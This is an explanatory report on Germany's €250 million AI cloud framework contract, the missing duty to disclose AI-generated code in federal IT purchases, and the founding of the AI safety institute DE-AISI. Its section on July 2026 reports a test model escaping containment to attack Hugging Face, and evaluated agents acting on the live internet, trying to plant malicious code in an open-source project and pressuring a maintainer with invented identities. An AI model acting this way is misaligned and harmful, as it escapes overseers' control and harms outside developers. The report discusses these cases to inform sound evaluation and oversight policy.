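# Germany's €250 million for secure AI and its stance on AI-generated code in government software

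## What the government said in October 2026

In October 2026 the German federal government answered two sets of written questions about artificial intelligence (AI) from the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. One set dealt with the risks of the most powerful AI models, and the other with AI-generated code, meaning code that an AI model writes wholly or partly, in software that federal authorities buy. The Bundestag's news service published a short report on each answer on 27 October.

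According to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), the government sees a need for more research into the safety of powerful AI. It is building its capacity to analyse and evaluate advanced models independently, and it supports common safety standards. The headline of the Bundestag's report on code, *Bundesregierung* (2026), is about the absence of a duty on suppliers to tell buyers which parts of their software are AI-generated. But the report first says the government views the use of AI in software development favourably, including in development for federal bodies, because AI can improve the quality of the work.

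Before noon on the same day, the technology site mobiFlip combined the two reports in an article, *Bundesregierung* (Hesse, 2026). Its headline translates as "Federal government: 250 million euros for secure AI, but no labelling duty".

The €250 million appears to be the maximum value of a computing services contract that the government signed in May 2026. It is not new money for research into AI safety.

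### The headline and the documents

The body of the article is more precise than its headline. Hesse writes there of "up to" €250 million for a framework contract on secure and sovereign AI platform services, so the sum is the maximum for that contract.

A framework contract fixes suppliers, terms and a maximum value, and authorities later place individual orders under it. The state may order far less than the maximum, and the contract obliges it to spend very little. In the tender notice for the AI platform, the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, or BMDS (2025), set the maximum at €249.6 million before tax and warned bidders that they would have no claim to any particular volume of orders.

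The money buys "platform services", which are ordinary government IT procurement even if the subject is new. The supplier provides and runs a computing environment with the specialised processors that AI needs, and authorities run their own AI applications on it. The first applications are to be an AI portal for the administration and a tool that speeds up planning and permit procedures.

Hesse names neither the buyer nor the suppliers, so the link to the May contract for the federal AI cloud is an inference, though a strong one. In October 2025 the ministry invited bids for platform services for AI applications on a "high-performance, secure and sovereign" cloud. That is nearly the wording Hesse reports a year later, and the amounts match when rounded. STACKIT's *A milestone for digital sovereignty* (2026), a statement of 20 May from the cloud company that supplies one of the winning consortia,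 had already put the project's value at about €250 million.

The October statement could also refer to another contract. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Cloud und GovTech*, compared the European procurement notices and found that a subsidiary of the association GovTech Deutschland had signed a contract worth up to €250 million with the IT company Bechtle in April 2026. That contract covers a portal for ordering and billing cloud resources. Cornelißen points out that this is not an AI service, and the buyer is not the federal government. The October wording fits the ministry's contract much better, but the matching sums leave some doubt.

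Hesse lists the cloud contract among the government's responses to the growing risk of cyberattacks, alongside the expansion of the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), the development of common standards and the continuous monitoring of IT systems. This makes the contract look like a safety programme and the €250 million look like the budget for the whole list.

The other half of the headline also leaves out a qualification. Hesse reports that the EVB-IT, the standard contract terms that German public bodies use to buy IT goods and services, "currently" contain no special duty to label AI-generated parts of the code. In the article's opening sentence, the government "forgoes" such a duty, which suggests that ministers considered a proposal and rejected it. But the duty could equally be missing because the terms were written before AI-generated code became a concern.

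"Labelling" is also the looser word, since a reader may well take it to mean the marks that tell the public a machine made a picture or a text. The narrower question here was what a software supplier must tell a public buyer about the code it delivers. The standard terms do not cover everything a supplier has to accept, since Hesse mentions additional contract clauses for sensitive development work at the federal IT service provider.

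### How a minor inquiry works

Both answers came through the minor inquiry (*Kleine Anfrage*), a routine form of parliamentary oversight in which the federal government must answer written questions in writing. Under the Bundestag's rules of procedure, a parliamentary group or at least 5% of the members may submit one. Opposition groups use it most. The government normally has 14 days to reply, and the president of the Bundestag can extend the deadline after consulting the questioners.

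The federal government (Bundesregierung) answered two earlier inquiries about AI within two weeks. On 17 July 2026, Lemke, Vogtschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung*, asked on behalf of the group Die Linke (The Left) how the government itself uses generative AI. The government's reply (Bundesregierung, 2026) is dated 31 July. On 9 July 2025, Jünger, Rupp and colleagues (2025), in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen*, asked on behalf of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) about AI systems that act on their own and about the oversight of safety research. The government's answer, published under the same title (Bundesregierung, 2025), is dated 22 July.

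In these papers, the questioners usually begin with a preamble that sets out their own view of the facts, and the Bundestag reprints it at the head of the government's answer. The answer to Die Linke therefore begins with a newspaper's finding that AI had written all of at least one speech by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. Although the document is titled "Answer of the Federal Government", this passage is the questioners' text, and the government does not adopt it by replying.

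An answer commits the government to rather little. The government uses it to report facts and state its position as of that date. Its force is political, since the questioners can quote it, ask again a few months later and criticize the ministry for any difference. It does not make law, amend the standard purchasing terms or create a budget, which only the Bundestag can adopt. So a sum of money in an answer normally refers to something the government has already decided or planned elsewhere, and that earlier decision is the place to find out what the sum means.

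The October answers appear to go back to two AfD inquiries. One, covered in the Bundestag's *AfD erkundigt sich nach Vibe Coding* (2026), concerned security risks and quality control when AI programs software for the federal administration. ("Vibe coding" is a colloquial name for programming by describing the desired result to an AI model and accepting its code with little or no checking.) The other, covered in the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026), started from Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that can quickly find weaknesses in existing code. The inquiries have consecutive document numbers, 21/8324 and 21/8325, but the news service reported them eight days apart, on 12 and 20 October. Its reports can appear later than the papers themselves.

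The news service *heute im bundestag* ("today in the Bundestag") belongs to parliament, not the government. Its editors reduce a printed answer, often many pages of numbered questions and replies, to a headline and a few paragraphs, so the phrase "no disclosure duty" in the October headline is an editor's summary of the government's position. Hesse then condensed two such summaries into one article, and the article into one line at the top. The article includes the words "up to" and "currently", but the top line, which is the part most people will have seen, omits both.

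### Three public bodies

Three federal bodies come up repeatedly in this subject. BMDS, the digital ministry under Wildberger, buys the federal AI cloud and places the federal administration's orders under the contract. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is Germany's cybersecurity authority. Its president and the interior minister presented its latest annual report on the state of IT security in November 2025, according to the Bundesregierung's *Lagebericht 2025 des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2025). ITZBund, the federal government's central IT service provider, may receive services under the cloud contract and also has the additional clauses for sensitive software development.

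### What "secure" covers

The German word *Sicherheit* means both "safety" and "security", and the adjective *sicher* can mean "safe" or "secure", so a German headline about *sichere KI* could refer to either. In the October reports, the word refers to three tasks that require different skills and spending.

One is the protection of IT systems from attack, which is the BSI's field. Here AI matters mainly as a tool for attackers. Hesse reports that the BSI expects AI to increase the threat, since attackers could exploit published vulnerabilities sooner and leave operators less time to close them. According to the Bundestag's *KI-Einsatz bei Cyberangriffen nur eingeschränkt nachweisbar* (2026), the government has so far been unable to prove the direct use of generative AI in any security incident at a federal body, although it assumes that attackers already use it. Such use is hard to detect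 after the fact, so the lack of proof doesn't mean it is rare.

Testing whether an AI model is itself dangerous is separate from securing the data centre it runs on, because a dangerous model can run on a perfectly protected server. Testers examine what the model can do, such as whether it can break into computer systems, and whether it stays within the limits its developers set. DE-AISI is to do this work for Germany. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, argues that the government does not know in enough detail what the most advanced models can do and what effects they have. Bitkom has an interest in how the state deals with AI companies, but its argument is consistent with the government's statement that it wants to expand its capacity for evaluation.

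The last task is keeping control of data and suppliers. This is usually called digital sovereignty, meaning the state's ability to run, control and replace its IT without depending on one supplier or foreign government. A secure system can still leave the state with no alternative if its only supplier raises prices, withdraws the service or has to obey a foreign court, and a domestic supplier can still have poor defences. BMDS scored security and sovereignty separately in bids for the cloud contract. Each counted for 20% of the score, alongside price (30%), performance (20%) and the technical concept (10%).

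The €250 million falls under IT security and digital sovereignty. In its description of the work, BMDS asks for encryption, identity and access management, logging, auditing and a procedure for leaving the platform, but not for tests of AI models for dangerous abilities. "Secure AI" is therefore a fair description of the platform where the applications will run, but it is misleading when applied to the models they use.

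These areas overlap somewhat. Mythos concerns the model testers because of its capabilities, and it concerns the BSI because every operator must fix weaknesses quickly once a model can find them quickly. This is probably why a single parliamentary answer could range from research needs to cloud contracts. The spending does not overlap in the same way, since money for platform services does not pay for model evaluations.

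### Timeline, October 2025 to December 2026

- **20 October 2025:** BMDS publishes the tender for the AI platform.
- **November 2025:** The government signs a non-binding letter of intent with the AI company Mistral and the software company SAP, according to the Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026).
- **19 May 2026:** BMDS concludes the framework contract with T-Systems and SVA, by Cornelißen's reading of the notices.
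- **22 May 2026:** T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026) announces the award and the withdrawal of complaints by Google and adesso.
- **June 2026:** The government decides to set up DE-AISI.
- **July 2026:** An OpenAI test model reportedly leaves its laboratory environment and attacks the AI platform Hugging Face; the BSI later examines the incident.
- **25 September 2026:** The Bundestag debates control of AI and digital sovereignty at the request of the Greens, as reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026).
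- **12 October 2026:** The news service reports the AfD inquiry on vibe coding and, in the Bundestag's *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), another on the tasks of DE-AISI.
- **20 October 2026:** The news service reports the AfD inquiry on Mythos and large language models.
- **27 October 2026:** The news service reports the two answers, and mobiFlip joins them in one headline.
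- **2 November 2026:** The AfD asks about AI models in cyberattacks on federal bodies, according to the Bundestag's *Veränderte Rahmenbedingungen für Cyberangriffe thematisiert* (2026).
- **9 November 2026:** The government answers the Greens' questions about GovTech Deutschland and mentions neither of the two €250 million contracts.
- **18 November 2026:** The news service reports the government's answer on AI in cyberattacks.
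- **3 December 2026:** The news service reports that the government has no binding framework agreement with Mistral and SAP.

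## The contract behind the €250 million, 2025 to May 2026

The sum that Hesse reports more likely comes from the federal AI cloud, but another German buyer signed a framework contract of almost exactly the same size less than three weeks earlier.

### Two contracts of the same size

GovTech Platforms GmbH, the subsidiary of GovTech Deutschland, signed its contract with Bechtle on 29 April 2026. Bechtle acts as a broker between public-sector projects and several cloud providers. According to Cornelißen, the contract runs for two years, with an option for two more. Bechtle's bid was one of three.

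The two contracts are easy to confuse. Deutsche Telekom's cloud is in Bechtle's catalogue, so its IT services arm, T-Systems (2026), described the Bechtle contract in a statement of 18 May 2026 as a framework agreement for "cloud and AI services". Four days later, T-Systems announced that it had won the contract for the ministry's AI platform. STACKIT, the cloud business of the retail group Schwarz, and the software company Codesphere also have a place in both contracts. Codesphere holds a separate GovTech contract worth up to €30.78 million for software that runs applications across several clouds. Cornelißen does not regard these overlaps as evidence that the two awards were connected.

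The word "sovereign" in the October statement fits the Bechtle contract badly. Bechtle's catalogue includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure alongside the European providers, so a government would be unlikely to choose the contract as an example of sovereign AI services.

The Bechtle contract is also central to a dispute about GovTech Deutschland. Municipal IT providers and a working group of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German association of computer scientists, accuse GovTech of building its own platforms alongside the official bodies. The digital ministry became a full member of GovTech Deutschland in January 2026, and its state secretary Markus Richter chairs the association's presidium, although the government says that federal staff take no part in the subsidiary's award decisions. Much of the dispute is over whether ministries may give GovTech work without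 a tender. That question does not apply to either of the €250 million contracts, since both buyers held a competition.

### From eleven applicants to two suppliers

The ministry chose a negotiated procedure for the AI cloud. In this type of tender, companies apply to take part, and the buyer invites those with the best experience and equipment to bid. The buyer can then discuss the bids with them before deciding. The procedure suits purchases that a buyer cannot fully specify in advance, such as a platform for AI applications that mostly do not exist yet.

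Companies had until 18 November 2025 to apply. In the tender notice, BMDS planned to invite four to seven of them to bid, with invitations going out on 5 December. It also reserved the right to award the contract on the first bids without negotiating, so there may have been little or no negotiation despite the procedure's name.

The entry conditions favoured established companies. An applicant needed average revenue of at least €10 million a year from cloud platform services over the previous three years. It also needed three reference projects, each with more than 2,000 simultaneous users, and at least one had to involve dedicated AI hardware. The ministry nevertheless marked the contract as suitable for small and medium-sized companies, and "especially" for start-ups. A young company could meet the revenue condition by relying on another company's figures, but it would still have needed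 the references.

Cornelißen counted eleven applications and six bids in the European procurement notices. The ministry could invite no more than seven companies to bid, so at least four of the eleven applicants were not invited. On 19 May 2026, it signed with two of the six bidders, T-Systems International and the German IT company SVA System Vertrieb Alexander.

The award notice lists only these two suppliers and gives subcontractors as "not yet known". The other names in the press come from the companies themselves. T-Systems names the software company SAP as its partner and describes their joint bid as the top-ranked one. STACKIT says that it and Codesphere are SVA's partners and that it supplies the infrastructure. There is no particular reason to doubt these statements, but they are also advertising. STACKIT's figure of about €250 million, for example, covers the whole project, but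 readers could mistake it for the value of SVA's share.

The October 2025 notice already provided for a framework with two companies, so the ministry had decided on two suppliers before it knew who would apply. According to iGuRu's *Germany's own cloud for its own AI*, the ministry said it needed two suppliers for performance and reliability. A second supplier also lets the ministry switch if the first becomes expensive or fails, but how useful this is depends on how easily applications can move between the two platforms.

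It is less clear how the two suppliers will share the work. The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) reports two lots, with 70% for the group around T-Systems and SAP and 30% for the group around SVA. The tender notice lists only one lot and gives no percentages. The contract terms could still include a 70/30 split, because the ministry places orders without a new competition between the two suppliers, and EU law requires such a framework to contain objective rules for choosing between them. If the percentages are right, they apply to whatever the state orders, so they do not entitle T-Systems to 70% of €250 million.

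According to T-Systems, Google and the German IT company adesso cleared the way for the project by withdrawing their complaints. In Germany, a company that considers a tender unlawful first complains to the buyer and can then apply to a review body, in this case the Federal Public Procurement Tribunal in Bonn. The buyer generally may not sign the contract during a review, so a long case could have delayed the platform by months.

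### What the suppliers provide

Cloud customers can rent bare servers and install everything themselves, or rent a finished application such as an email service. The ministry chose platform as a service, which lies between the two.

Suppose an authority wants a program that checks whether planning applications are complete. Its developers pack the program into a container, a standard package that includes everything the program needs to run the same way on any suitable server. The platform starts the container and assigns it graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that carry out an AI model's many parallel calculations. It also checks which staff may use the program, encrypts the data and keeps a log.

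Some months later the developers want to replace the AI model inside the program. For this, the ministry requested support for MLOps (machine learning operations) pipelines. These automated steps typically test a new version of a model, put it into service and monitor it so that staff notice if its results get worse. It also asked for "reproducible" operation, which means developers can rebuild the same environment later. This matters to an authority that may have to explain why its program flagged one application and not another.

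Applicants had to show that they could run clusters of GPUs with very fast connections between the chips. The largest AI models do not fit on a single chip, so several chips must share the work and exchange data constantly. The ministry's minimum standard was NVLink 3.0 from the US chip company Nvidia, which dates from 2020 and was undemanding for a tender in late 2025. The notice does not give a number of GPUs, so it cannot be used to work out how much computing power €250 million would buy.

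The platform has to be "cloud-agnostic", meaning that applications should not depend on the special features of one provider's cloud, and it has to connect to the data centres that authorities already run. Both conditions should make it easier to leave a supplier. BMDS is less strict about openness. It asks for the "appropriate" use of open standards, open interfaces or open-source components, so suppliers could comply without using open-source components. Cloudmagazin reports that open-source requirements are part of the contract terms, which is plausible, but the notice alone does not confirm it.

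The service description does not include any AI model. The applications come with their own models, and the choice of models is a separate decision with its own disputes.

### KIPITZ, the first large user

The AI portal that the suppliers must run from the start is KIPITZ, which ITZBund operates. According to heise online's *Invisible Revolution*, the portal is meant to give federal staff access to generative AI, including large language models like those behind ChatGPT, through a secure interface. ITZBund's own software is closed source, but the models are open source, and the state can run them on hardware of its choice. The aim is to let civil servants use such tools without sending sensitive data to US technology companies' servers.

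According to Heise online, the open-source models in the federal administration run mostly on the administration's internal infrastructure. The cloud contract changes this for KIPITZ, at least in part, because the portal is now to run on a platform that private companies supply. Some of it could stay in federal data centres, since the platform has to integrate systems that run there. The protection of any data that leaves the state's own machines will depend on the contract, the encryption and the suppliers' conduct.

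For 2026 the government planned to spend €1.7 million from the budget on KIPITZ, and it estimated the hardware costs at €40 million. Heise online appears to have taken both figures from the Bundesregierung's (2025) answer to Die Linke on 21 November 2025. The two amounts are hard to reconcile with each other, let alone with the cloud contract. If KIPITZ rents its GPUs under the contract, the state may not need to buy all of that hardware, and part of the €40 million would be spent on orders to T-Systems and SVA. If ITZBund buys the hardware anyway, the €40 million is in addition to the contract. The published figures do not show which is the case, so they cannot reliably be added to the €250 million or subtracted from it.

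### Conditions and bonus points

In its notice, the ministry distinguished between conditions that every applicant had to meet and features that only earned extra points in the selection of bidders. Much of the reporting, however, presents the contract's security features as firm requirements.

| Subject | Condition of entry | Extra points |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) and ISO 9001 (quality management), or equivalent | C5 attestation, or proof that the audit has begun |
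| Location of data centres | EU or European Economic Area | None |
| Protection against outages | Two sites at least 5 km apart, with separate buildings, cooling and power | At least three sites, two of them at least 200 km apart |
| Encryption | For stored data and data in transit | Encryption in the hands of the client |
| Access | More than one proof of identity for administrators | Operation on the zero-trust principle |

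Surprisingly, an applicant could qualify without an attestation under C5, the BSI's catalogue of security criteria for cloud services. An independent auditor attests that a provider meets the criteria. An applicant without an attestation would have started at a disadvantage, because C5 accounts for up to 11 of the 56 points available in the selection round. Most of those come from reference projects, which earned three points each if they had an attestation.

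Zero trust is a security principle under which a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. Cloudmagazin lists it among the terms of the contract, but in the October 2025 notice it was an optional feature worth a single point. The suppliers may well have promised it in their winning bids, which would normally make it binding.

BMDS gives two examples of encryption options the platform should offer. With "bring your own key", the authority creates the key and the cloud provider stores and uses it. With "hold your own key", the authority keeps the key itself, and the provider can't read the stored data without it. The second option gives stronger protection, but an AI model normally needs its input in readable form, so the data is exposed while the GPUs process it unless the hardware has special protection for this phase.

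The notice doesn't mention classified material. The ministry referred bidders to the detailed specification and draft contract for further requirements, which could include a rule on classified documents. Without evidence of such a rule, "secure" can't be assumed to mean "cleared for state secrets".

Protection from foreign law is mostly indirect. BMDS reserved the right to exclude companies from countries that have no agreement with the EU on access to public contracts. This does not affect US companies, because the United States is a party to the international Agreement on Government Procurement, which covers the tender. A data centre in Frankfurt does not put a US provider out of reach of US law either, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 allows US authorities to demand data that such a provider controls, wherever it is stored. Apart from encryption, the main safeguard in the tender was the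 score for sovereignty. It counted for less than price, so a bidder could have made up for a low sovereignty score with a low price.

The question did not arise in that form because the ministry chose two German companies. Their nationality probably limits the reach of foreign courts more than any condition in the notice does. Some dependence on other countries remains, since the GPUs, for example, are likely to come from the United States.

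### How the ceiling turns into spending

BMDS estimated that it would need services worth €208 million before tax over four years. The €250 million in the headlines is the contract's ceiling of €249.6 million, rounded up. The ceiling is exactly 20% above the estimate, which suggests that the ministry simply added a fixed percentage as a reserve.

EU law requires a public buyer to state the maximum value, or ceiling, of a framework contract in advance, so that companies know what they are competing for and the buyer cannot keep adding work without a new tender. Once orders reach the ceiling, the contract is used up. There is no guaranteed minimum, and BMDS told bidders to allow for this in their prices.

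The contract initially runs for one year, and the ministry can extend it three times by a year each. Over the full four years, the ceiling averages €62.4 million a year.

If a ministry needs €2 million worth of computing for a new application, BMDS places the order on its behalf, and the order binds the ministry. The ministry does not sign a separate contract with T-Systems or SVA. The state has then committed €2 million. The remaining €247.6 million is available for further orders, but the state has no obligation to spend it. Five such orders a year for four years would total €40 million, or 16% of the ceiling, and journalists could still correctly describe the contract as worth "up to €250 million".

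Two bodies can place orders, BMDS and govdigital. Govdigital is a cooperative of public IT providers, mainly from the federal states and municipalities, and can order for itself and its members. This allows the platform to become the shared infrastructure for all three levels of government that T-Systems advertises. It also means that some of the €250 million, if spent, may not be federal money.

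The amounts exclude value added tax, which is 19% in Germany and which public authorities usually cannot reclaim. Orders up to the ceiling would therefore cost them about €297 million, though they will probably spend less than the headline €250 million.

Most of the funding was not yet guaranteed when the tender began. BMDS described €200 million as secured, but added that for €195 million of this there was a "justified expectation" that the funding could be secured. Taken literally, this means that only €5 million was firmly available in October 2025. Funding for another €49.5 million, about a fifth of the ceiling, was still uncertain. Later budgets may have secured more of the money. A ministry that plans four years ahead has to rely on budgets that parliament has not yet passed, so this wording does not in itself indicate a problem.

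It is unclear how much BMDS and govdigital have ordered since May 2026. If the contract's first year began when the ministry signed, the ministry has until May 2027 to decide whether to extend it.

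## The new AI safety institute and the incidents of summer 2026

The government founded the institute, DE-AISI, after a public debate about one AI model, Mythos. Hesse lists DE-AISI next to the cloud contract, but the institute receives none of the €250 million.

### Mythos and the problem of access

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model could uncover vulnerabilities in operating systems and delayed the model's release, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read data or take control of a machine. Flaws in operating systems are especially serious because every other program on a computer depends on its operating system, and a handful of operating systems run most of the world's computers.

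The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. A company that learns of a flaw in its software first can fix it before anyone exploits it, but an attacker who finds it first can break in until someone notices. Anthropic's delay gave defenders some time, mainly those who could use the model or learn its findings from someone who could.

The German government could not use the US model at first, Newswav reports. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of a preview version. Bitkom cites this evaluation when it argues that AI now directly affects Germany's national security.

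Wählisch, who teaches international relations at the University of Birmingham, writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) that AI security gained wider attention in Germany when people discussed the potential use of the Mythos model in cyberattacks on the country's financial system. Wählisch does not describe any such attack taking place.

### Two failed tests in July

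In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing reportedly left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models and data sets. The BSI later examined the incident. Many organisations use files from Hugging Face, so a successful attack there could harm people who have never dealt with OpenAI.

The UK AISI had a failure of its own in the same month. As Wählisch recounts, AI agents that the institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers. The institute's own team discovered and disclosed this, and set out to change its testing practices.

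Evaluators take such risks because a heavily restricted model may not show what it can do. They often switch off some of its safeguards and give it tools and internet access, which makes it easier for a test to affect outsiders. The two failures seem to call for different remedies. OpenAI's model reportedly escaped an environment that should have contained it, so OpenAI needed stronger barriers. The UK institute deliberately gave its agents internet access but did not actively monitor them, so it needed someone to watch them and stop the test.

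Germany had decided to found its institute the month before, so neither incident can have been the reason, but both matter for how the institute should work. Wählisch wants DE-AISI to limit what agents can reach, monitor them continuously and have independent reviewers examine serious incidents. He thinks the institute's own security should face the same scrutiny it applies to AI companies.

### From Seoul to Berlin

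At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany endorsed a statement of intent in which governments pledged to support the development of AI safety institutes and build links between them. By June 2026, Bitkom counted nine countries that already had such an institute, including France, Japan and China.

The National Security Council made the decision on 8 June 2026. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which includes members of the government and representatives of the security authorities. According to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the institute is to pool the state's capacity to analyse modern AI models and their risks, work that the BSI had done until then. The article's subheading also assigns the institute a review of laws for emergencies, but this is probably a mistake, since the summary assigns that review to the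 council.

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, gives the most detailed account of what followed. In July, the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure. In early August, a BMDS spokesperson reportedly confirmed that a "nucleus" was already at work and in contact with partner institutes in France and the UK.

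The nucleus is a virtual institution, meaning it relies on capacity at two existing authorities. The BSI covers security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecommunications and electricity, covers safety.

The formal announcement came on 31 August and named Berlin as the seat for the first phase. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) notes that the institute began work without a photo call or much ceremony. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a notice from the city's business promotion service, says it "officially opened its doors". This wording suggests a new organisation with its own premises, which the virtual nucleus was not. The notice also names the digital and interior ministries as joint founders.

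BMDS has announced a second phase in which the institute will cover more subjects and have more capacity. It is then to assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and pass security-relevant findings on to companies and civil society. On 27 October, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding and intended to build it up step by step.

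### Testing without the power to regulate

DE-AISI is to evaluate models scientifically and advise the government. It cannot ban a model, fine a company or order changes. The BSI has said that the institute will not regulate or carry out market surveillance, as Pralle and colleagues report.

Those powers belong to the bodies that enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office in Brussels supervises the companies behind general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities check the AI systems that companies sell or use. In Germany, the financial authority BaFin remains responsible for banks, and the states' media authorities for the media. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) coordinates the system and supervises product sectors that had no such supervision before.

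If a German bank used a general-purpose model to assess loan applications, BaFin would supervise the bank's system and the AI Office would supervise the model's developer. DE-AISI could examine whether the same model would help a criminal break into the bank and report the result to the government.

Pralle and colleagues argue that Germany has reason to test models that an EU office already supervises, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The AI Act also defines systemic risk by a model's effects on the EU market, so a danger that mainly concerns one country could receive less attention.

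The weak point of the arrangement is the Bundesnetzagentur's double role as a regulator and a member of the nucleus. DE-AISI needs to see models before release, when companies can still change them, but companies decide whether to grant this access. A developer might fear that information it shares voluntarily with the institute will reach the Bundesnetzagentur, which could then ask the European Commission to use its enforcement powers against the company. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two authorities and keep confidential information about individual developers to itself.

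Wählisch has the opposite worry, that the institute could find a serious danger and he sees no formal route from a finding to corrective action. He asks which authority could demand changes, when the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office must become involved, and when the public should be told. He points out that companies can advertise that a government institute has tested their model without disclosing the results.

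These two concerns are hard to reconcile. A strict separation would encourage developers to cooperate, but if the institute found that a model was dangerous, it could not warn the authorities with the power to respond. The government could allow an exception for serious and urgent threats and tell developers about it in advance. Some developers might then withhold their most worrying models, although they would lose the benefit of the institute's tests.

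France avoided founding a separate legal entity. According to Wählisch, its institute brings together four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. Germany's nucleus is similar for now, but most German proposals are for an institution more independent of regulators.

### Which risks, and which models

The council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* says the goal is to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), an entry by the industry association KI Bundesverband in the Bundestag's lobbying register, also calls for an institute to prepare Germany for AI-supported cyberattacks. It further calls for Germany and Europe to develop their own AI systems to detect, analyse and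 repel such attacks.

Bitkom wants the institute to cover a wider range of dangers, including offensive cyber capabilities, mass manipulation, the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. It would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other bodies. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment, health care and policing.

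The main disagreement is therefore about harms to people's rights and everyday lives. There is much less resistance to including biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, and the nucleus already covers safety alongside security. The case for Bitkom's limit is partly practical, because a small team that has to test models for bioweapons risks and also examine hiring software could do both badly, and other authorities already deal with discrimination and data protection. The limit also suits Bitkom's members, which include AI providers and users who would rather not have another public body examine their products.

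The DFKI researchers' approach has a different advantage, because many more people will encounter AI in a job application or a benefits office than in a bioweapons plot. An institute with strong technical staff could help the authorities responsible for areas such as employment and benefits, but it could do so as an adviser without making all these areas part of its core work. The institute has few resources at present, so the narrower mandate seems more realistic.

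DE-AISI could use the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk to decide which models to examine. Pralle and colleagues think this would miss some specialised models, such as genome language models, which learn patterns in genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also want the definition to include non-proprietary models. Anyone can run a model whose files are freely available, and its developer cannot withdraw it after a bad test result. However, a very broad definition would give the institute more models than it could examine.

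While the institute's scope remains undecided, developers may also be reluctant to show it unreleased models, because its remit could later expand towards regulation.

### The case for a state-owned company

Bitkom wants the government to set up DE-AISI as a federally owned GmbH (limited liability company). Pralle and colleagues also consider this a promising option. The institute would have the legal form of a private business, but its task would remain public.

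The main argument concerns pay. A German rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. A large AI company could therefore offer a researcher several times what DE-AISI could. The payroll platform Rise, which Pralle and colleagues cite, found that pay for AI safety specialists had risen by 45% since 2023. The ordinary pay scales will make it hard to recruit the "world-class experts" that digital minister Wildberger wants for the institute.

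SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, is a precedent. It is a GmbH with its own law, which lets it decide for itself to exceed the pay limit if it has compelling reasons. Federal money normally has to be spent within the year, but the law also lets SPRIND carry over 30% of its annual federal allocation. If DE-AISI had the same right and received €60 million a year, it could keep €18 million for the following year. This would help if a new model appeared in December and the institute needed to buy a lot of computing time in January.

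Few people have argued publicly against a GmbH, but there are reasons to doubt the case for one. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that the advantages do not come from the legal form itself. Parliament has to grant the exemption from the pay limit and the right to carry money over, so a GmbH without such a law would gain much less. It is also unclear whether an ordinary public body could obtain similar freedoms.

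The UK AISI, which Bitkom wants Germany to copy, is part of the British science and technology ministry, yet it pays better than the rest of the civil service. This weakens the claim that an institute has to be a company to move fast and pay well, though the comparison is not conclusive because German pay rules are different.

A GmbH would not make the institute politically independent either. As the only shareholder, the federal government would appoint the managing director and could issue instructions. Pralle and colleagues see this as an advantage because it keeps the institute accountable. Wählisch is more concerned about political influence and points to the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and focused it more on national security, innovation and competitiveness. He recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom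 to publish inconvenient findings. The government could write all three into the founding law of either a company or an authority.

Bitkom expects the institute's mission, speed of work and technical quality to attract top researchers more than salary does. It wants the government to appoint a technical director with an international reputation first, and to release funding in stages as the institute hires top researchers. Staged funding would prevent a well-funded institute with mediocre staff, but it could make recruitment harder, since good candidates may not join before the money is certain.

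### Berlin for now

Several places competed to host the institute. Bavaria proposed Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag supported Dresden and Darmstadt. The Saarland campaigned hardest for its capital, Saarbrücken, which has the DFKI, the CISPA cybersecurity centre and branch offices of both the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. The Saarland's head of government, Anke Rehlinger, offered to help with the rent for a time.

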